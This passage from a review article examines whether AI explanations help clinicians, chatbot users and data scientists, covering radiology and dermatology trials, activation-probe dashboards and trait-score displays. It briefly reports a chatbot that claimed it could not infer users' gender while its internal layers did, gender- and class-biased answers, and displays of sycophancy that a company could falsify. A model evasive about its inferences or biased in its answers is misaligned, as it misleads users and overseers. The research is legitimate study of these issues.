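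Lack of time is a less convincing reason in this trial, because the participants answered a web survey with no patients waiting, but it may matter more in hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, links overreliance in a few studies to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), doctors in a simulated intensive care unit prescribed treatment for six cases of sepsis after seeing an AI's recommendations, some of which were unsafe. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), reports that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

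The clinicians in Jabbour's trial were also fairly young, with a median age of 34. They treat such patients but don't specialize in reading X-rays. Specialists given a better kind of explanation might have done better.

### Radiologists given reasoning text

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tried both changes at once in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list.

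One group worked without AI, and three groups got help from GPT-4. Of these three, the first got a short answer giving one diagnosis with little or no justification, the second got the five most likely diagnoses with a brief reason for each, and the third got one diagnosis with reasoning text. The researchers left the model's mistakes uncorrected.

| Help received | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
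|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Reasoning text | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. This is the best result for explanations among the large clinician trials described here. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

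The trial supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15, so radiologists in the reasoning group received slightly better advice as well as a fuller explanation. As a rough estimate, if a radiologist is right 90% of the time when the AI is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, one more correct AI answer in 20 cases would add 2.5 points to her score, about a third of the 7.2-point gap.

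Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a regression that controlled for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, reasoning text kept a significant advantage over the short answer. It had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were either correct in every format or wrong in every format. On those cases, the reasoning group scored 94.0% and the group with lists scored 95.8%. The researchers rightly point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference, but those are also the cases in which the groups received advice of different quality. In another check, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the advantage over the short answer was significant only at the 10% level.

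Radiologists shown reasoning text followed 30.4% of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Those shown the short answer followed 30.6% when its brief justification was also wrong and 25.0% when the justification was correct. Reasoning text therefore did not measurably reduce overreliance, although the figure for the reasoning-text group comes from only 92 decisions, by 23 radiologists on four wrong diagnoses.

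The reasoning was also flawed every time the diagnosis was wrong, so a radiologist who read the steps carefully could in principle have caught every error. The results for right diagnoses suggest that few radiologists judged the advice this way. They accepted 90.8% of right diagnoses when the reasoning was sound and 94.0% when it was flawed. With the short answer, the corresponding figures were 90.1% and 81.2%. The gain seems to have come mostly from radiologists rejecting good advice less often, which reduced underreliance. This is still a better result than lay participants usually got, because overreliance did not rise.

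The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though it imitates how doctors think through a difficult case. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. The radiologists did not seem to notice these differences, since they rated all three kinds of help about equally useful.

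GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so they too would have scored higher by copying it. The radiologists used it in late 2025, but the version dated from early 2024. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, which would strengthen the case for deferring to it and give doctors less practice at catching the errors that remain.

### Text that sounds like a colleague

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found less favourable results for text explanations in *Fool Me Once?*, a study of 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 chest X-rays. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images in each of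 four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, a text explanation, or both.

The text came from a model trained on routine radiology reports, so it described the location, size and severity of findings as a human radiologist would. The map was made with Grad-CAM, a common technique that uses the internal layers of the image network. The map therefore partly explains the model's internals, though the doctor sees only a coloured region.

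Accuracy over all the images did not differ significantly between the four conditions, because gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only the text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only the map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants nevertheless preferred the text and ranked the map last, below no explanation. They also thought the AI with maps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

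Kayser and colleagues also had three experienced radiologists rate how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Clinical correctness is different from faithfulness. An explanation can be largely correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, a text might correctly describe a shadow in the left lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. When the AI was wrong but the text was comparatively correct, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

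When good explanations came with right advice and poor explanations with wrong advice, maps and text together made people 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the advice, people who saw maps would have been better off without them. A doctor can't tell from a single case whether the two match.

Kayser's participants got some use from maps that were visibly wrong, whereas Jabbour's got little or none. The instructions may partly explain the difference. After every image, Kayser's participants rated how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right, which constantly reminded them to look for errors. The researchers also doubled the pay of the top fifth of performers. A hospital could copy the reminder more easily than the bonus, but both take time. Decisions took an average of 36.0 seconds without an explanation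 and 43.1 seconds with the map and text.

Spitzer's radiologists did not show this overreliance when given reasoning text. They had more expertise than Kayser's participants and had to make their own diagnosis rather than only agree or disagree with the AI's. Either difference could explain the result, and no trial has yet varied them separately.

### Named features in skin cancer diagnosis

The clinical study closest to testing an internal-mechanism explanation comes from dermatology. Chanda and colleagues built an AI that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. It first looks for characteristics that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion or thick branching lines, then diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma characteristics. The explanation names the characteristics found and outlines where they appear. Because the diagnosis depends on these characteristics,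 the explanation accurately describes the model's last step, in terms dermatologists already know. It doesn't explain how the network determined that a characteristic was present.

In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with both diagnoses and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnoses. Adding explanations brought it to 73.2%, which was not a significant further increase. But with explanations, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%.

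When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. This increase was also not significant, but it is in the direction expected from the experiments with lay people. Accuracy fell most with explanations among clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument that produces these images, while those most involved in the field tended to benefit. The system also flagged uncertain predictions, but this had no effect on how much clinicians trusted them.

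A second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), reported a better result. Balanced accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnoses alone to 82.7% with explanations added, a statistically significant increase. The researchers used a more accurate AI than in the earlier study and no longer asked participants to rate their confidence and trust. The explanations also showed only the characteristic that the AI was most confident about, whereas the earlier ones had shown all the characteristics, including doubtful ones.

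To improve accuracy, the researchers also gave the network a separate output for the diagnosis, so the displayed characteristics no longer determined it. The explanation helped more in the study where its link to the diagnosis was looser. Too many other things changed to tell whether the looser link caused the improvement, but the two studies provide no evidence that faithfulness itself helps doctors. A dermatologist can use "black dots at the edge" to re-examine the lesion whether or not the dots determined the model's diagnosis.

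The dermatologists saw the same 16 images in both phases, always with explanations second, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely because doctors have poor memory for medical images, but practice could help even someone who recognised none of them. They do not report whether the dermatologists rejected more of the AI's wrong diagnoses when shown explanations. They tracked eye movements and found that, with or without explanations, dermatologists examined a case less closely when the AI agreed with them, as did the participants in Spillner's experiment.

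### Trust is easier to measure than safety

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images. The trials by Jabbour, Kayser and Chanda are not among them, so the review offers largely separate evidence. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that directly measured it. An improvement in decisions was reported in 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured effects on them.

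Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by deliberately including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two had positive results, two negative, one mixed, and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on cases it had misclassified. In the other, more detailed explanations made clinicians less accurate. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support the assumption that simply providing an explanation makes AI safer.

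The quality of the research is low. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged about 60% of the studies to have a high risk of bias. Saliency maps and similar methods, used in 37 of the studies, did worse in the more careful ones. In one, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions and to 88.5% when maps were added, but the second increase was not significant. When the maps led surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In another, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and maps while treating real patients during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they did not change their diagnoses.

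The reviewers are more hopeful about explanations that show similar cases or name medical concepts. In one small study, ten clinicians saw the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which improved their accuracy, although Bansal and colleagues tried a similar idea with lay participants without clear success. In a second study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These two studies produced the only two positive safety results.

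This ranking of methods is uncertain. The largest study in favour of examples had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts. A study of six clinicians found that showing scores for medical concepts together with typical examples increased their confidence in the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. The reviewers discuss this study under saliency maps and similar methods, but it is at least as much evidence against the concepts and examples they favour.

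### What a clinician can check

Suppose an AI flags possible pneumonia and gives the explanation "consolidation in the lower left lung", which means that fluid or other material has filled the air spaces there. A doctor can look for the consolidation on the X-ray. If it isn't there, the explanation is false and she should be much more sceptical. If it is, pneumonia becomes more likely, however the model works. As in the maze experiments, this kind of explanation makes the answer easier to check.

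If the reason is "low bone density", the doctor may agree that the bones look thin, but she knows that this is no evidence of pneumonia. She can reject the reason without knowing anything about neural networks, provided it is given in words rather than as colour on a collarbone. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives a similar example from intensive care, where a model that predicted deaths in hospital relied partly on visits from a priest. Any nurse there could explain that link and why it would be a poor guide to treatment.

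The doctor cannot check whether the stated reason was the real one. If the AI reports consolidation and the X-ray shows it, the explanation will look correct even though the model may have based its prediction on the patient's age. She also cannot detect a bias from one patient, because some 82-year-olds do have pneumonia and the biased model will be right about them. An auditor who compared predictions across many patients of different ages could find the bias. The auditor could then warn the doctor that the model reports pneumonia too often in patients over 80, which would be more useful than a heatmap. Jabbour's trial did not test such a warning.

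A hospital could instead hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment on treatment decisions for acute respiratory failure, in which 125 clinicians saw inaccurate AI predictions and 134 used a system that withheld them. Withholding the predictions restored part of the accuracy lost by relying on them. But when the AI gave no prediction, clinicians who were new to AI, unlike those with experience of it, were more likely to leave patients untreated who needed treatment. Staff may therefore need to learn that a missing prediction does not mean the patient is well.

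## Chatbot users shown readings of the model's internal state

Three studies have gone further than the clinical trials and shown ordinary chatbot users numbers that researchers computed directly from a language model's activations. Such displays are still rare. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven tools for looking inside models and classifies only the three from these studies as tools for lay users.

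One study showed users what a chatbot had inferred about them. The other two showed users traits of the chatbot, such as empathy or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The results for trait displays are much harder to interpret because users can't check a chatbot's empathy score the way they can check an inference about their own age.

### The chatbot's estimate of its user

People reveal a lot about themselves to a chatbot without meaning to, and its answers may change as a result. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TalkTuner, a system that shows users what one open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, has inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

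To train their probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They found no suitable dataset, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary people. They added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the gender of this user is", to each conversation and trained the probes on the activations at the end of that sentence.

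Asking the chatbot for the imaginary users' attributes would have been easier, but its answers were poor. The table shows how often each method identified them correctly.

| Method | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot as a user would | 48% | 10% | 60% | 41% |
| Making the chatbot finish the sentence | 60% | 86% | 45% | 77% |
| Reading the activations with a probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

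When the researchers asked about gender, the chatbot usually replied that it could not make assumptions. In one such conversation, its intermediate layers contained the right answer, but the last two layers overrode it. A user who asked would have been misled, so in this case looking inside the model was more informative than asking it.

Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes without the added sentence, which might itself have prompted the inference. These probes used the activations at the end of the user's last message and were right at least 91% of the time. Both sets were less accurate on Reddit comments by real people, where they identified gender correctly 85% and 70% of the time.

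The researchers also tested whether the estimates affected the chatbot's answers. They shifted the activations towards one kind of user or its opposite and compared the answers to 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the kinds of user for at least 93% of the questions. In one example, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

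Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Most were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of their age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. The researchers did not ask participants for their socioeconomic status, so they could not check the dashboard's estimate of it.

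The dashboard was less accurate for women. Averaged over all turns, including early ones when the chatbot had little information about the user, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Chen and colleagues read the chats of the six women whose conversations lasted more than four turns and found that the dashboard had labelled three of them male. One had asked for camping ideas, one had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and one had written that she didn't own any dresses.

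These numbers are too small to establish a general gap, and it is unclear what caused this one. LLaMa2Chat may associate camping with men. The probes may also have learned the stereotype from their training data, because the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to make sure that each conversation reflected the user's gender, which was likely to produce clichés.

The dashboard can be wrong about a user and still correctly show what the chatbot has inferred. One man saw that the dashboard had labelled him female while the chatbot was recommending dresses, so the label apparently matched the model's own estimate. The researchers saw this several times. The 78% figure therefore measures how well the chatbot's estimates fit its users, not how well the dashboard reads those estimates.

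### User control as a reason for disclosure

TalkTuner also let participants change the estimates by setting an attribute such as "male" to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot would then answer again. Nearly half of them found biased answers this way. One participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary after he set his socioeconomic status to low. The researchers had not expected this kind of bias. Another got much shorter answers after changing the education or socioeconomic setting. Three participants found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

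These comparisons are better evidence that a bias exists than of how large it is. The control adds a fixed amount to the activations, and Chen and colleagues found that adding more in the direction of high socioeconomic status made the chatbot suggest more expensive cars and apartments. An ordinary conversation might shift the activations less than the control does.

Still, giving users control is a good reason to show them these readings, even if they don't improve users' decisions. In the loan example, a probe returned 0.91 for "recent immigrant". The applicant would know at once whether that was right. If she could change the value and run the application again, she could also see whether the recommendation changed. This is a simple version of the intervention test that Barez and colleagues require of mechanistic research, and she could do it without any training.

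A user can correct a chatbot's assumption about their gender by typing "I'm a man", without access to activations. But Chen and colleagues argue that typed details stay in the chat history, where a company may use them for training, and that chatbots can fail to use what users told them earlier. Five participants said they preferred the controls to writing long prompts, though the study did not compare the controls with typed corrections. The dashboard may help mainly by alerting people to wrong assumptions they would not have thought to correct.

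*Steerable Chatbots* (2025) applies the same idea to preferences. It explores lifestyle-planning interfaces that let users directly adjust a chatbot's activations. Like a preference, an adjustment can be strong, weak or reversed. These controls serve users who want different answers, even if they learn nothing about the model.

Giving users control can also leave them to deal with a problem that the developer should fix. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the best settings "didn't actually match my profile". Another participant pointed out that a poor user might not enjoy having to mark herself as poor. The bias also remains for users who never change the settings. A developer who heard about the shortened Maldives trip could test the model on thousands of matched requests and try to remove the bias for everyone.

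Five participants said they were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's estimates of them, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of their details for targeted advertising. Huang and colleagues share this privacy concern and argue that users should have rights to access, correct and erase such data. But participants did not usually treat their discomfort as a reason to hide the estimates. One said that if the chatbot always had a model of her, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

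Ten participants linked their trust to the accuracy of the estimates, and several trusted the chatbot less after finding stereotyped answers, which is a sensible response to evidence of bias. Participants still liked the dashboard, and rated their wish to see the estimates in future at 6.11 out of 7.

### From average activations to a trait score

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a display for people who design their own companion chatbots by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The display predicts from the prompt how strongly the chatbot will show eight traits. Five, including empathy and humour, concern style or manner, and three concern safety: sycophancy, toxicity and hallucination (presenting invented information as fact).

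The researchers first found a direction in the activations for each trait. For empathy, they had another model write five pairs of opposite instructions. One instruction in a pair might ask for compassion and the other for detachment and a focus on facts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, then answered 40 questions under each instruction, giving 400 answers. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and the researchers discarded those that did not show the intended trait. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activations for the unempathetic answers from the average for the empathetic ones.

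*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same subtraction as a way for developers to monitor or adjust a model's character without retraining it. Karny and colleagues used it to produce a score for lay users:

s = (a · b) ÷ ‖b‖

Here b is the trait direction and a is the activation at the last token (word or word fragment) of the new system prompt. The dot product a · b multiplies the matching numbers in a and b and adds the results, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. The score, called a projection, measures how far a extends in the trait direction.

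Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the empathetic answers average (5, 6) and the unempathetic ones average (2, 2). The direction is then (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. If a new system prompt produces the activation (4, 2), its score is

(4 × 3 + 2 × 4) ÷ 5 = 4.

To make traits comparable, the researchers divided each positive score by the highest score they could get from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. If the maximum for "empathetic" was 8, a score of 4 would appear as 50%. They scaled negative scores the same way and showed them under the opposite label, "unempathetic".

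A score of zero in this formula does not necessarily mean neutral. In the example, the average unempathetic answer scores (2 × 3 + 2 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2.8, so the display would label it empathetic. With other numbers, a neutral or mildly kind answer could be labelled unempathetic.

Karny and colleagues checked their scores against system prompts that a model had written to express each trait at one of five strengths. The requested strength accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores (R²) for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. So two of the three safety readings were among the least reliable. R² can't be used to detect a misplaced zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged.

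### More trust in the same chatbots

Eighty people used this system to design a chatbot for emotional support. Forty-two saw the predicted traits as a coloured wheel, with longer wedges for stronger traits, and the rest saw only a list of definitions. Everyone could talk to their chatbot for ten minutes and revise its instructions.

People who saw the wheel rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and their finished chatbots had similar traits. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, or more satisfied with the result.

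Trust was the only clear difference. After the conversation, people who had seen the wheel rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those who hadn't. Karny and colleagues conclude that the display significantly increased trust.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The group with the wheel was already slightly, but not significantly, more trusting before seeing it, and the change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in trust afterward had a p-value of 0.042, the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to fall below 0.05, and one such result in ten could easily be chance. If the effect is real, it is not clearly a benefit, because the display made people trust their chatbots more even though those chatbots were no different from the other group's.

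Participants in the study also tried to predict the trait scores from their own prompts, and misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. But their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 traits. This suggests that they had a reasonable idea of which prompts would produce more empathy, and that much of their error came from misjudging where a given amount falls on the scale.

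Participants made these predictions before anyone saw the wheel, and the researchers did not ask for new ones afterwards. The study therefore tested whether seeing the wheel made people more confident in their predictions, but not whether it made the predictions more accurate.

One participant described the kind of warning the researchers had hoped for. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the wheel that the chatbot didn't prioritise these, and then got false information from it. More people might have benefited from a harder task. Karny and colleagues point out that most reasonable instructions produce an acceptable support chatbot, so there may have been little to fix.

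### Live readings during a conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can change during a conversation, and a reading of its initial instructions can't show this. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) therefore compared a live display with a static one in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, dropped hallucination, and included six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

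The live score comes from the activation at the end of the user's latest message, just before the chatbot replies. The formula now divides by the squared length of the trait direction, so the score in the two-number example would be 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 instead of 4. The final display doesn't change, because the maximum shrinks by the same factor.

Each of the 246 participants had two conversations, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bolder chatbot willing to role-play. Nobody saw a display in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions:

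- 81 people saw only a list of the traits and their definitions.
- 85 saw a static wheel based on the system prompt, which never changed.
- 80 saw a wheel that updated after every message, a chart of how each trait had moved, and alerts marking the largest change.

Participants rated the six traits from −10 to +10 before and after each ten-minute conversation. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to +1 and measured each person's error as

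√[(1/6) × the sum of (rating − displayed score)² over the six traits].

For their main comparison, they used the average score over the whole conversation. They calculated the same scores for people who had no display.

Squaring gives extra weight to large disagreements. If someone's ratings differ from the scores by 0.3 on every trait, the error is 0.3. If one of those differences grows to 1.38, the error rises to about 0.63.

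People who saw either display made smaller errors than those who saw none (d = −0.36). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. A value of −0.36 means that a random person with a display would make a smaller error than a random person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the display had no effect. People who saw the live display also made smaller errors than those who saw the static one (d = −0.32, p = 0.037). The benefit appeared mostly in conversations with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores were harder to predict.

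Among people without a display, self-rated ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and trust rose by 0.27. Neither rose significantly among people with a display. Karny and colleagues think the displays tempered overconfidence. They may be right, but a significant rise in one group and no significant rise in another does not prove that the groups differed. Their explanation also fits poorly with the earlier study, in which people with a display ended up more trusting.

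### The display as its own answer key

Karny and colleagues describe the lower error as better calibration to the model's behaviour. But they measured agreement with the score, which people with a display could see. People without one had to guess both how the chatbot behaved and how an unfamiliar instrument would score that behaviour.

Suppose a chatbot is mildly kind, and a perfect measure of its empathy would read +0.2, but a fault makes the display show −0.2. One user believes the display and rates the chatbot −0.2. Another has no display, reads the replies carefully and rates it +0.2. The study would give the misled user an error of zero on this trait and the correct user an error of 0.4, so it would record the faulty display as a success.

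Something like this may have happened to one participant, who asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator, and afterwards described it as "very kind and empathetic". The live display had shown a negative empathy score on every turn, averaging −0.38. The participant had looked at the display but preferred to judge the replies directly, and gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating, +1. That rating put the participant among the least accurate 12% or so, and Karny and colleagues treat the case as a failure to use the information on the screen.

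The researchers acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. The replies are better evidence of how the chatbot treated this person than the score is. The model's internal state might have led to colder behaviour later, which would have made the display a useful early warning, but the study did not test this.

There are at least two other explanations. The score's zero point may not be neutral, so "unempathetic" could be the wrong label for a small negative number. The trait direction may also mix coldness with practicality, because the unempathetic instructions told the model to focus only on facts, and a request for career advice calls for facts. The empathy score also went negative when another participant asked about a retirement account, and it averaged −0.46 when a third moved from politics to retirement savings.

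The retirement question came from a participant with the static display, which showed mild empathy throughout. This participant found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The score that researchers calculated in the background had averaged −0.51 over the last nine turns. So the scores sometimes match what users notice in the replies, even when users can't see those scores.

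One of the two defences Karny and colleagues offer is that the score has good independent support. In their validation, R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits, a large improvement on the first study. But this R² measured how well the scores matched the trait strengths that a model had written into system prompts. Three people checked a sample of the prompts and placed them within about one point of the intended level on a ten-point scale. They did not rate the chatbot's replies, so the validation shows that the score tracks the chatbot's instructions, not that it matches what a user experiences.

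The sycophancy score also remained hard to interpret during conversations, though sycophancy is one of the traits a user would most want to know about. When the researchers sent the assistant messages designed to make it sycophantic, the score rose by an average of only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for empathy. A user watching the display couldn't tell whether the model hadn't become sycophantic or the score had failed to detect the change.

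Their other defence is that participants could not just copy an answer from the screen, because they had to judge the conversation as a whole. Some evidence supports this. If people had copied the last wheel they saw, one might expect the live group to come closer than the static group to the final score, but it came significantly closer only to the average. However, the instructions asked people to rate the "activation level" of each trait, which is the quantity on the display, and did not ask for an average. The displays also had their largest effect (d = −0.49) on the ratings before the conversation, when participants had the wheel beside the rating form.

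The study shows that lay people can read such a display and use it in their judgements. This could not be assumed, since many participants in Spillner's experiment barely looked at explanations. To show that the study's participants also learned about the chatbot's behaviour, researchers would need a standard independent of the scores. They could ask people who had not seen the scores to rate the transcripts, or ask participants to predict whether the chatbot would endorse a false claim.

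For each trait, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) separately recorded the projection score, another model's rating of the written response, and the choice the model made, such as how much money it shared with another player. A display that helped users predict how much the model shared would have taught them something about its behaviour. A faulty score would also have much more difficulty passing this test.

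A separate standard would also guard against dishonest displays. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could lower the displayed sycophancy to make its chatbot look more truthful. Its customers would then agree closely with the display, which would register as good calibration on the error measure.

No participant in the three studies had to make a decision with serious consequences. TalkTuner's users planned outfits and holidays, and participants in Karny's study talked to chatbots for ten minutes at a time. Nobody had to accept or reject advice on a question with a known right answer, so the studies can't show whether the displays affect overreliance. The models had between 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. Researchers would also have to find the directions again in each new model.

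### Sparse autoencoder features and other research tools

No published experiment appears to have shown sparse autoencoder features to lay users and measured what they did with them. Researchers have tested feature browsers mainly on people who already know the field. The 12 participants in *ConceptViz* (2025) were computer science students with experience in language model research, and the five in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) were doctoral students working on interpretability or explainability.

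In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to a consumer product. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features in a recommender system, and suggest labelling these features and offering them to users or editors as "knobs" in a control panel. A user could turn up a feature and see whether she liked the new recommendations, which she could judge well even if the label was slightly wrong. If she were refused a loan and shown a list of features, she would have no similarly immediate way to check it.

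*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of researchers' own tools on ordinary people. It adapted two other techniques for people with no background in AI research. The logit lens shows which words the activation at each layer is closest to. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. In the paper's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When the user drags an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower onto this one, the answer becomes "Paris".

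The experiment randomly assigned 61 people to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how language models are built. Afterwards, everyone took a 13-question test on how such models produce text. Unlike in the calibration study, the answer key didn't depend on the display. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers, and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more.

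PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than diagram users did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), but answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). These differences are also uncertain, but they are a reason not to rely on people's own reports of what they learned. PatchLens did encourage people to explore, as 21 of its 32 users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 diagram users. PatchLens users also found the session less mentally demanding.

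Before building PatchLens, the researchers ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens. Ten finished, and nine of those found something potentially interesting. One student was looking for gender stereotypes and gave the model a list of pairs, such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending with an unpaired "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably for "copilot". The student had a promising lead from a single prompt, but didn't know how to use the tool to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior".

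## Data scientists and engineers using interpretability tools

Studies have found that many technical readers also misread interpretability tools, often with great confidence. People who build and test models can run further experiments, which is a common reason for reserving the tools for them. The philosophy student who found a lead with the logit lens lacked technical training and didn't know how to follow it up.

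### Faults that data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then tested whether interpretability tools help people notice those problems. Eleven participants with machine learning experience each received a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

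Participants also received charts from one of two popular tools. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each input, so the charts show the whole model. Five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a more complex model's prediction among inputs such as age and education.

The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. The model learned to associate age 38 with high income, so its predictions jumped at that age.

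| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Set age to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different names | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into wide bands | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked if the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
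| Too little evidence | Asked for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 |

Most participants noticed the last two problems, which were questions about the model's limits rather than faults hidden in the data. Participants found the four hidden faults only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though each question pointed to the affected input and any expression of doubt counted as success.

Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the effect at age 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, saw that the result matched SHAP's and gave the highest possible confidence rating. The test used the same altered data, so it reproduced the error.

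Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools. About half saw scrambled charts, in which the least important inputs appeared to matter most. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it, nor significantly more likely to mention suspicions. Across all groups, about two-thirds leaned towards deploying the model. Only 2% to 6% could accurately describe what the charts' scores meant, depending on the chart, and about half didn't understand the scores at all.

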